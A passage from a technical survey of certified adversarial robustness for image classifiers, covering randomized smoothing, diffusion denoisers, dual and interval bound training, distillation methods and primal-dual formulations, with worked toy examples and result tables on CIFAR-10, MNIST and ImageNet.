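On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.64/√3,072 = 0.0115, or about 3/255. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, the same L2 radius guarantees less than 0.5/255. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before people or networks stop recognizing them, which offsets part of this loss.

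Smoothing is a weak way to certify the L-infinity budgets that most adversarial training uses. Certifying the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) certified about 25% of images at radius 1.75. At the much smaller budget of 2/255, they certified 68.2%, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%.

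### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

The radius is large only if the base classifier labels noisy copies consistently. An ordinary network never sees such images during training and often mislabels them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training. For each image, their training program:

1. draws between one and eight noise patterns;
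2. searches for the small L2 change that most lowers the average probability of the correct class over those patterns, reusing the same patterns at every attack step;
3. adds the patterns to the attacked image and updates the weights on the resulting noisy copies.

The attack uses the loss on the averaged probabilities, not the average of the losses. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the losses and found it ineffective. Attacking the base classifier without noise, as in standard adversarial training, also gave lower certified accuracy, because it does not prepare the network for noisy images.

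The proof of robustness still comes entirely from the vote. Adversarial training raises p_A on more images, and if it fails, the procedure returns smaller radii or abstains. A weak training attack therefore does not invalidate the certificate, although it can make robust accuracy measurements misleading. A larger training budget raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones.

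### Denoising before classifying

Training a new network for each noise level is a lot of work, so *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoiser, a network that removes Gaussian noise, in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee covers the denoiser and classifier together, but the classifier alone is no more robust than before.

The early denoisers did not work well enough to match noise-trained networks. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with published diffusion models. They run the model once, at the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ. Running all the steps gives sharper images but tends to add details that belong to another class. Part of the improvement comes from training diffusion models on many noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a classifier labelled 72.3% of the denoised CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared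 with 60.1% when the denoiser had been trained on that noise level alone.

The table gives certified accuracies at several L2 radii. The CIFAR-10 figures for smoothed adversarial training are from Salman and colleagues, and the rest are from the comparison by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.5 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
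|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| Smoothed adversarial training (2019) | 73% | 58% | 38% | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| Purpose-built denoiser (2020) | 56% | 41% | 19% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | – | – | – |

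The diffusion denoiser improved results most on ImageNet at radius 0.5, where clean accuracy also rose from 67% for Cohen and colleagues' network to 82.8%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues claim the best results on ImageNet up to radius 2, but in their table another method is slightly ahead at radii 1.5 and 2.0.

On CIFAR-10, much of the gain came from extra training data, since the classifier in the last two rows had trained on a large set of other images. With pre-training and unlabelled images, the adversarially trained network of Salman and colleagues reached 81% at radius 0.25 and 63% at 0.5, about the same as the diffusion method. A fine-tuned classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 76.7% and 63.8% at the same radii, still better than adversarial training without extra data.

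Each figure in a row uses the best noise level for that radius, so no single classifier achieves the whole row. On ImageNet, the diffusion method with σ = 0.25 certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1.0. With σ = 0.5, it certified 67.8% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0. Someone choosing a classifier should compare complete curves at one noise level.

In the diffusion method, the classifier sees slightly wrong images, because the denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, return to adversarial training to address this. They use a search like PGD to find noise that the denoiser handles badly, and train the classifier on the results. They report the highest certified accuracies so far for L2 changes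 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, certify many denoising steps that adapt to the image by adding up how much each noisy step can reveal about the image. This improves both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

### The costs

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image using 100,000 noisy copies, and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. The diffusion method processes 825 CIFAR-10 copies a second on a newer processor, so certifying one image takes about two minutes and certifying the whole test set takes about two weeks.

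Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer noisy copies of the image, but the classifier may abstain. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions inside the certified radius by moving the image to a point where the top class wins by only a small margin. The theorem applies to a vote over all possible noise, whereas a vote over a few copies can pick the wrong class by chance. This is why repeated queries helped the attacker in the tests by Lucas and colleagues.

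*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the passes. It approximates the network by a linear function around the image, calculates how noise would spread the network's scores, and samples votes from that calculated distribution. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices and no need for noise training. However, the confidence bound then covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution. With σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 14, and a network is unlikely to be linear over that distance. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee does not depend on this approximation, so the faster certificates are not equivalent to theirs.

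### A hybrid with Lipschitz layers and attention noise

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with limits on how much the network can enlarge the difference between two inputs. Its design, HyCAS, replaces each convolution with three parallel branches. One removes fine detail, one uses random filters, and all three scale their filters so that filtering cannot enlarge this difference. Each branch then multiplies its output by a random "attention" mask with values between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the original output, which can at most double the difference.

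If the whole network at most doubles differences, a change of length r can lower the top score by 2r and raise the runner-up by 2r. The label is then safe for any r below a quarter of the gap between them. A gap of 2 gives a radius of 0.5. This is a deterministic kind of certificate, separate from the smoothing vote, and it has three problems here:

- Ten blocks that each double a difference can together enlarge it 1,024 times. Dhar and colleagues correct for this by scaling down the final scores, but that shrinks the gap by the same factor.
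- The proof requires masks that do not depend on the image, yet the detailed description calculates them partly from the image's features. If a feature rises from 10 to 11 while its mask rises from 0 to 1, the output goes from 10 to 22, which is far more than double the change.
- The algorithm returns whichever certificate has the larger radius, with its label. The two certificates cover different classifiers, so an attacker might make the algorithm switch to the other one and return a different label, even inside the stated radius.

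The smoothing certificate avoids the first two problems because it holds for any base classifier.

On CIFAR-10, HyCAS has a certified accuracy of 70.1% at radius 0.25, 56.7% at 0.5 and 36.8% at 1.0. Dhar and colleagues call this state of the art, but they do not compare it with smoothed adversarial training or diffusion denoising. Salman and colleagues achieved higher certified accuracy at every radius both papers report, using the same ResNet-110 design, though they chose from a wider range of noise levels. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, HyCAS certifies 55.6%, compared with 71.1% for the diffusion denoiser in 2022. Dhar and colleagues also list ordinary smoothing at 0% for this radius with σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues reported 49%.

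With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 0.95. HyCAS's certified accuracies of 36.5% at radius 1.0 and 8.5% at radius 2.0 must therefore come from the weaker certificate.

Dhar and colleagues train separate networks for the two kinds of test, using Gaussian noise for certification and adversarial training for attacks, so the results don't show that one network does well on both. On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs, clean accuracy is 97.2% in the certified tests and 74.6% in the attack tests. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, HyCAS scored 65.8% on this dataset, compared with 63.3% for the next-best method and 54.2% for plain adversarial training. Its lead over the next-best method is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is about 3.4 points.

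Even the larger lead over plain adversarial training is uncertain. The attacker computes each adversarial example with one fixed noise draw, but the network classifies it with a new one, and Dhar and colleagues do not report an attack that averages gradients over many draws. Their 70.1% on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD would put a ResNet-110 close to the record, held by a network trained on 300 million synthetic images, so a weak attack is the more likely explanation. There also appears to be a reporting error, because HyCAS has identical scores under PGD and the stronger AutoPGD in all eight medical-image settings, down to the standard deviations, whereas plain adversarial training loses 1.5 to 3.6 points under AutoPGD.

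HyCAS also takes about 15 times as long per pass as an ordinary network. Each pass takes 68.3 milliseconds, so certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies would take almost two hours.

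## Training on a dual upper bound of the loss

Randomized smoothing gives statistical guarantees, mainly against L2 changes. Other methods prove robustness directly from the network's weights and are better suited to L-infinity budgets. During training, these methods minimize an upper bound on the loss over all changes within the budget.

### Bounds from below and from above

PGD returns the loss at one perturbation, and the worst perturbation is at least as bad, so an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that minimizing a lower bound is risky because the measured loss is too low wherever the attack misses the worst perturbation, which draws training towards weights that make the attack fail. Catastrophic overfitting is an extreme case of this. An upper bound is too high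 wherever it is loose, so minimizing it tends to steer training away from weights that make the bound loose.

Take a toy network with one input z, whose clean value is 1, and a budget of 2, so the attacker can choose any z from −1 to 3. A single ReLU unit outputs h = max(0, z), and the correct class leads by the margin

2 + 0.5z − h.

The true minimum of the margin is 0.5, at z = 3, where the logistic loss is 0.474. But a PGD run that starts at a negative z moves the wrong way and stops at z = −1, where the margin is 1.5 and the loss is only 0.201.

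To bound the margin from the other side, let z and h vary separately, with h anywhere between 0 and 3, and add a term for any mismatch between them:

2 + 0.5z − h + λ × (h − max(0, z)).

In the real network the added term is zero, so every margin the attacker can reach is also a value of this expression. Its minimum over all z and h therefore cannot exceed the true minimum for any λ, a fact called weak duality. The minimum is −1.5 for λ = 0, 0.5 for λ = 1 and −2.5 for λ = 2. All three are valid bounds, but only the bound for λ = 1 proves that the attacker cannot change the label. The dual problem is to find the λ with the highest minimum, and a rough solution still gives a valid bound.

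Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, apply this to whole networks, with one Lagrange multiplier λ for each equation that links a unit to the previous layer. The minimization then splits into small, easy problems, one for each unit. The method works with any activation function and gives a valid bound whenever it is stopped.

Because cross-entropy falls as the margins rise, a lower bound on the margins gives an upper bound on the loss. In the toy network, this upper bound is 0.474 at λ = 1 and 1.701 at λ = 0. Both bounds depend on the weights, so a training program can differentiate and minimize them like any other loss.

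### Wong and Kolter's linear program

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, train deep ReLU networks on such a bound. For each image, the method:

1. finds a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u for the input of every ReLU unit;
2. replaces each ReLU with a set of linear inequalities;
3. bounds the smallest margin between the correct class and each other class under those inequalities;
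4. computes the loss from these margins and updates the weights.

In the second step, a unit whose input cannot change sign is already linear and needs no approximation. For any other unit, the inequalities describe a triangle. If z lies between −1 and 3, as in the toy network, they are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ 0.75(z + 1).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (−1, 0) and (3, 3), and its slope is u/(u − ℓ) = 3/4. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 0.75. The triangle's area is 1.5, whereas the rectangle that allows any h from 0 to 3 for every z has an area of 12.

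Minimizing a margin under these inequalities is a linear program. If the minimum is positive for every wrong class, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. If it is negative for some class, the image may still be safe, because the inequalities also allow activations that no real image produces.

Solving a linear program with a variable for every activation, once for each image and wrong class, is far too slow for training. Wong and Kolter's main result is that a single backward pass, much like backpropagation, gives a feasible solution of the dual problem. The pass starts from the margin and multiplies by each layer's weights in turn. At a ReLU, it multiplies by 0 if the unit is always off and by 1 if the unit is always on. If the unit can switch, it multiplies by u/(u − ℓ) where a larger output would lower the margin, and by a free number α between 0 and 1 where a larger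 output would raise it.

Every choice of α gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − ℓ) as well, which makes the whole pass linear. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), this is equivalent to replacing the triangle with the strip between two parallel lines. For the example unit, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1), and the strip's area is 3, twice that of the triangle.

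The bound starts with the margin of a linear network that replaces every switching ReLU with a line through zero. In the toy network, this margin is 2 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 1.75 at the clean input. The bound then subtracts the most an attacker can reduce that margin, which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, or 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. It also subtracts a correction for each switching unit, here 0.75. The result is 0.5, which equals the true minimum. In larger networks, the corrections add up and the bound is usually below the true minimum.

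On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, a small convolutional network trained this way scored 98.2% on clean digits and 95.9% under PGD, with a certified accuracy of 94.2%. An ordinary network scored 98.9% on clean digits but had a certified accuracy of 0%. Training on the dual bound took about five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter did not test on CIFAR-10.

### A semidefinite dual and learned dual variables

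Raghunathan and colleagues worked at the same time on networks with one hidden layer. They bound how steep the margin can be anywhere within the budget, since no attack can change it by more than ε times the largest possible sum of absolute gradient entries. Finding that maximum exactly resembles a famous NP-hard problem on graphs, MAXCUT. They therefore use a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the products of pairs of unknowns with the entries of a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. The dual of this relaxation is to minimize, over a list of numbers c,

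D × (largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c), or 0 if that is negative) + sum of the positive entries of c,

where M is a D-by-D matrix built from the weights and diag(c) is the matrix with c on its diagonal. Any c gives a valid bound. M does not depend on the image, so one calculation per pair of classes covers the whole dataset.

Their MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 65% at a budget of 0.1, compared with 94.2% for Wong and Kolter's. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in networks, because the semidefinite method could not handle convolutional networks with several layers. When Wong and Kolter used similarly small networks, their method had lower certified error than the semidefinite method but higher clean error. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) later used a related method to bound deeper ReLU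 networks, writing each ReLU as a set of quadratic constraints.

Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, make use of the fact that any values of λ give a valid bound. They train a second network to predict good values for each image, at the same time as the classifier learns, so no optimization problem has to be solved inside the training loop. If the second network predicts badly, the bound becomes looser but remains true. Their method needed 6 minutes to match Wong and Kolter's MNIST result and 20 minutes to reach its own best:

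| Images and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 98.2% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Learned dual variables | 98.8% | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Wong and Kolter | 79.6% | 66.3% | 59.3% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Learned dual variables | 83.4% | 66.9% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Learned dual variables | 48.6% | 32.7% | 26.7% |

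To their knowledge, the last row reports the first nonzero certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, though the network mislabelled more than half of the clean images.

They also tested a version that sets every λ to zero. On MNIST, this crude bound still led to a certified accuracy of 95.0%, higher than Wong and Kolter's. On CIFAR-10, it came within 1.4 points of the version with learned λ values when both were trained on the bound alone.

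### Why looser bounds often train better

With every λ at zero, the dual reduces to interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, an interval with centre c and radius r becomes

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of the interval. The computation needed is similar to that of an extra forward pass or two.

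IBP ignores how units depend on each other. In the toy network, it combines the lowest z (−1) with the highest h (3), which cannot occur together, so it computes a minimum margin of −1.5 when the true minimum is 0.5. Yet training on these loose bounds often produces higher certified accuracy than training on tighter ones. In results collected in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), IBP certified 35.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, while CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds for the last layers' scores, certified 32.6%.

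One explanation is that tight bounds are harder to optimize. Some tight relaxations pick the lower line for a ReLU according to whether u or −ℓ is larger, so a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump, whereas interval bounds change continuously with the weights. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that attributes this difficulty to such jumps.

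Training also adapts the network to the bound. Melis and colleagues cite a finding that training with IBP produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly tight, while training with other relaxations does not. A bound that is loose for an arbitrary network may therefore be good enough for a network trained with it. However, the restriction on the weights lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP networks score about 67% on clean images, compared with 88.7% for an adversarially trained network of the same design.

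Loose bounds are not always better. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, CROWN-IBP certified 22.1% of images and IBP 19.8%. Tuning also affects the comparison. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran the same automated search over settings for each method, which raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 almost six points above the best published result.

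### Mixing attacks with bounds

IBP training is unstable at the full budget from the start, so the training program raises the budget gradually from zero, often over 80 epochs or more. Later methods also soften the bound itself:

- CROWN-IBP (2020) uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and a backward pass with linear bounds for the output, then usually shifts towards pure IBP as the budget grows.
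- SABR (2023) runs PGD, draws a small box near the perturbation it finds, and computes interval bounds for that box only.
- MTL-IBP (2024) adds the two losses: α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (PGD loss).

In the toy network, suppose PGD finds z = 3 and SABR uses a box a quarter of the full size, from z = 2 to z = 3. The interval bound on the margin is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, which is much closer to the true value of 0.5 than the full range's bound of −1.5. For MTL-IBP, suppose PGD gets stuck at z = −1. With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.951, halfway between the PGD loss of 0.201 and the IBP loss of 1.701. De Palma uses α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255, where a small share of the IBP loss is enough to make the network's robustness provable.

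The losses of SABR and MTL-IBP are no longer upper bounds, because SABR leaves out most of the allowed region and MTL-IBP can mix in a PGD loss that is far below the worst-case loss. A separate program called a verifier must therefore prove robustness after training. Most verifiers use branch and bound. When the bound for an image is too loose, they pick a ReLU whose input could be negative or positive and handle the two cases separately. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every such ReLU, so verifiers set a time limit for each image, commonly around ten minutes, and count the image as uncertified if they haven't finished by then.

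Tighter duals can reduce the number of splits, so tight relaxations remain useful for checking a trained network even where they are a poor choice for training it. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) proves that its dual gives bounds at least as tight as any from the 2018 dual of Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues.

The two newest methods also train a student network to imitate a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to reproduce the features in the teacher's last hidden layer, using both attacks and interval bounds. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean versions, and adds the IBP loss.

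### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same budget

The table compares students trained with these two methods with their teachers. The last row is from CC-Dist and the others are from AD-CERT. All the networks have seven layers.

| Images and L-infinity budget | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
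| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 40.3% | 25.3% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 14.0% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's certified accuracy is less than one point below its accuracy under AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so better proofs could raise this network's certified accuracy by less than one point. Training the network to be provable had a larger effect, lowering clean accuracy by 20 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 5. The teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack is 42.0%, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma's teacher at this budget had no certified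 images among the first 500.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores 73.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, about twice the student's certified accuracy. That network is much larger and was trained on far more images, so the comparison overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof. In these comparisons, SortNet has the best certified accuracy at 8/255 of any deterministic method without extra data, 40.4%. Instead of using ReLUs, it has an architecture that limits how much any output can change when the input changes. Smoothed adversarial training certified fewer images than AD-CERT at 8/255, but more at 2/255.

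Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Well-tuned plain IBP certifies 35.3% of images, only half a point less than AD-CERT, though AD-CERT has five points more clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues likewise find that all four methods they tuned contribute to the best available trade-offs at this budget, with IBP and CROWN-IBP ahead where clean accuracy matters more. At 2/255, certified accuracy has improved more, by about nine points since IBP.

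Small differences between the newest methods mean little. AD-CERT beats the published CC-Dist result at 8/255 by 0.3 points, but De Palma's average over six CC-Dist runs has a 95% confidence interval of half a point either way. Melis and colleagues also report a 5.4-point lead for AD-CERT at 2/255 when both methods run in their own code. But CC-Dist reached only 59.8% there, compared with 64.4% in De Palma's runs, so most of that lead comes from a weak rerun of CC-Dist, probably caused by the teacher.

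Many published figures are also somewhat too high because researchers in this area commonly choose settings on the test set, as De Palma did. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, every method's results were worse. Holding out those images left fewer for training, which may explain part of the drop.

### What limits scaling to ImageNet

Wong and Kolter's method needs a pass through the network for every input dimension, and another for every unit that can switch between active and inactive. An MNIST digit needs at least 784 passes, and a 224 by 224 colour photograph at least 150,528. They called this "completely infeasible" for ImageNet and suggested random projections as one way to reduce the computation.

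IBP removes this obstacle, but its intervals widen with depth. If the absolute weights into each unit add up to 3, every layer can triple the radius, and seven layers can multiply it by 3⁷, or 2,187. Training can prevent this only by keeping the weights small, which limits what the network can learn. This is one reason the field still uses a seven-layer network. When De Palma used CC-Dist to train a larger network, a PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it scored 74.0% on clean images, compared with 81.6% for the seven-layer network. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) adds that, until recently, bound-based methods could handle few kinds of architecture.

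Verification also takes a lot of computing time. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's student network took about 90 hours to train on one graphics processor, and its teacher took another 30. Verifying the 50,000 test images would take an estimated two weeks. Much of that time may be avoidable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds, which reduced the total for their SABR networks from 1,585 to 227 hours without changing which settings came out best. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that can be verified quickly rather than run verification longer to get a few more proofs.

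Faster verification alone would not make the ImageNet results useful. The student is certified robust on 14.0% of the reduced images at a perturbation budget of 1/255, a quarter of the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and it mislabels more than 70% of the clean images.

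## Duality as a way to set the trade-off during training

In certified training, dual variables bound the loss on a single image. Duality can also apply to the training problem as a whole, where it sets how far an attacker may move the images or how much clean accuracy counts. This gives no guarantee about individual images, but it can replace a weight that the trainer would otherwise choose by hand, such as β in TRADES.

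### A multiplier as a price

A Lagrange multiplier is a price on breaking a constraint. Suppose a trainer wants the lowest robust loss R(w) that keeps the clean loss C(w) at or below a limit ρ. Instead of enforcing the limit directly, the training program minimizes

R(w) + ν × [C(w) − ρ],

where ν is the price of each unit of clean loss above the limit. If ν is too low, the best weights break the limit. If it is too high, they give up robustness for a lower clean loss than the trainer asked for.

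A primal-dual loop finds the price during training by alternating two updates:

1. Hold ν fixed and update the weights to lower the expression above.
2. Hold the weights fixed and replace ν with ν + η × [C(w) − ρ], or with zero if that is negative.

Here η is the step size for updating the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier rises while the clean loss is above the limit and falls when the loss is below it.

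For example, consider a single weight w with R = (w − 1)², C = w² and ρ = 0.25. For a fixed multiplier ν, the best weight is 1/(1 + ν). At ν = 0, this gives w = 1 and a clean loss of 1, four times the limit. With η = 1, ν rises from 0 to 0.75, 0.83 and 0.88, and approaches 1, where w = 0.5 and the clean loss equals the limit. Fixing ν at 1 from the start would lead to the same weight. In a simple problem like this, learning ν avoids a search for the right fixed value but gives no better trade-off than that value.

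### A price on moving the images

Adversarial training usually lets the attacker move an image anywhere within the budget at no cost. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace this hard budget with a price on distance. They minimize the average over the training images of

max over x′ of [ ℓ(θ, x′) − γ × c(x′, x) ],

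where ℓ is the loss, c is the cost of moving the image x to x′, typically the squared distance, and γ is the price. The attacker moves the image only as far as the rise in loss is worth the cost.

A linear loss, θ·x, shows the effect. The gradient of θ·x′ − γ‖x′ − x‖² is θ − 2γ(x′ − x), which is zero at

x′ = x + θ/(2γ).

With θ = (2, −1) and γ = 5, the attacker moves the image by (0.2, −0.1). This raises the loss by 0.5, and the penalty on the squared distance is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which leaves a net gain of 0.25. For a linear loss, the net gain is always ‖θ‖²/(4γ), so the method amounts to an ordinary penalty on large weights.

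Most networks have no such formula for the inner search, but a large enough penalty weight γ makes the search easy. Suppose the loss is smooth, so that its gradient with respect to the image changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most L, while the penalty, γ times the squared distance, curves upwards by 2γ everywhere. If 2γ is greater than L, the loss minus the penalty curves downwards in every direction and has a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches quickly. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ L because they allow for penalties with less curvature. For the logistic classifier with weights (2, −1), L is 1.25, so any γ above 0.625 is enough. A single peak also rules out ties for the worst perturbation, and it is when such ties occur that a PGD training step can raise the worst-case loss.

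The price corresponds to a budget on the whole dataset. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of images is the lowest average cost of moving the images of one to form the other. Sinha and colleagues use a duality result which states that the highest average loss over all distributions within a distance r equals

min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γ × r + average of the inner maximum at price γ ].

An attacker with this kind of budget can use most of it on the images where the loss rises fastest. Because the formula takes a minimum over γ, any single γ gives an upper bound on the rise in loss. In the linear example with γ = 5, the bound at r = 0.05 is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the true maximum. At r = 0.2, the same γ gives a bound of 1.25, but the true maximum is 1.0.

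The paper guarantees a bound of this kind on the average loss, both for the training sample and for new data from the same source. The bound does not certify the label of any given image, and it does not give a robust accuracy at 8/255, because the attacker may move some images much further than others. It is also practical only for small to moderate robustness, since a high penalty on perturbation size keeps the perturbations small.

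Most image classifiers do not meet the smoothness condition because the kinks in their ReLU units rule out any finite L. Sinha and colleagues also prove that the inner search is NP-hard for ReLU networks. They recommend smooth units such as ELUs, which replace the kink with an exponential curve. Even then, L depends on the weights and changes during training. They suggest computing the curvature at each training image, but this check is approximate because the curvature may be higher elsewhere along the attacker's path. For smooth losses, they prove that training approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, which may not be the best set of weights. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial training took at the time.

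### Moving weights, perturbations and prices together

PGD training finishes its search for a perturbation before each weight update. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, instead keep a perturbation u for every training image and improve it gradually over the whole of training, along with the weights. They also replace PGD's projection with a price v for each image. If h(u) is the amount by which the perturbation exceeds its budget, the updates are

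new u = u + α × (gradient of the loss − v × gradient of h), new v = v + α × λ × h(u), or zero if that is negative.

Here α is the step size and λ is a further multiplier on the total loss. A perturbation may exceed its budget for a while, but the penalty for doing so then rises and brings it back. This avoids the repeated attack steps, though the program has to store a perturbation the size of the image for every training example.

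Esfandiari and colleagues prove that the updates converge to the robust optimum if the loss is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbations. They acknowledge that deep networks do not meet these conditions. Even logistic regression fails the concavity condition, since its loss is convex in the input. Sinha's penalty supplies the missing concavity. The version for deep networks also departs from the theorem by using simpler step sizes and two scaling factors found by trial and error. The evidence for this version therefore comes from experiments on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, where the researchers report significant robustness with less computation than PGD training or TRADES.

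### A limit on the clean loss

*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) introduces DALE, a method that minimizes the average robust loss subject to an average clean loss of at most ρ. DALE uses the primal-dual loop to learn the multiplier ν, which weights the clean loss.

The duality-based method rewrites the inner maximization before applying the loop. It assigns each image a number t and minimizes the average t, under the constraint that the loss at every allowed perturbation of an image is at most that image's t. The lowest possible t is then the worst-case loss for that image. This kind of problem is called semi-infinite because it has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints, one for each perturbation.

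Each constraint has its own multiplier. For one image, the multipliers must add up to 1, because otherwise changing t could lower the Lagrangian without limit. They therefore form a probability distribution over perturbations, and the search for the worst perturbation becomes a search for the distribution with the highest average loss. Robey and colleagues show that, if the distribution may not be too concentrated, the best one has the form

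probability of δ = max(0, loss at δ − μ) / γ,

where μ is a cut-off and γ (unrelated to Sinha's price) makes the total equal 1. Suppose only three perturbations are possible, with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. With μ = 0.4, their probabilities are 0, 1/7 and 6/7, and the average loss is 0.93. With μ = 0, the probabilities are proportional to the losses and the average is 0.76. As μ approaches 1, all the probability moves to the worst perturbation.

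A spread-out distribution over perturbations can match the worst-case loss exactly only if the loss is flat at its peak. Otherwise, the average loss under it gets close to the maximum only if the distribution concentrates near the worst perturbations. Robey and colleagues' conclusion that finding the worst perturbation is not essential to solving the robust problem is therefore true only in a limited sense.

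To draw perturbations, they set μ = 0 and use Langevin sampling, which adds noise to gradient steps:

new δ = project [ δ + η × sign( gradient of ln(loss) + √(2ηT) × noise ) ].

The temperature T controls the amount of noise. The gradient of ln(loss) has the same signs as the gradient of the loss, so the procedure is PGD when T = 0. On CIFAR-10, the noise is multiplied by only 0.0001, so the procedure is close to PGD in practice. Larger factors reduced robustness. True samples from the μ = 0 distribution would probably make poor attacks, because almost all of a 3,072-dimensional box consists of noise-like perturbations that barely raise the loss, and these would far outweigh the few harmful ones.

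### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

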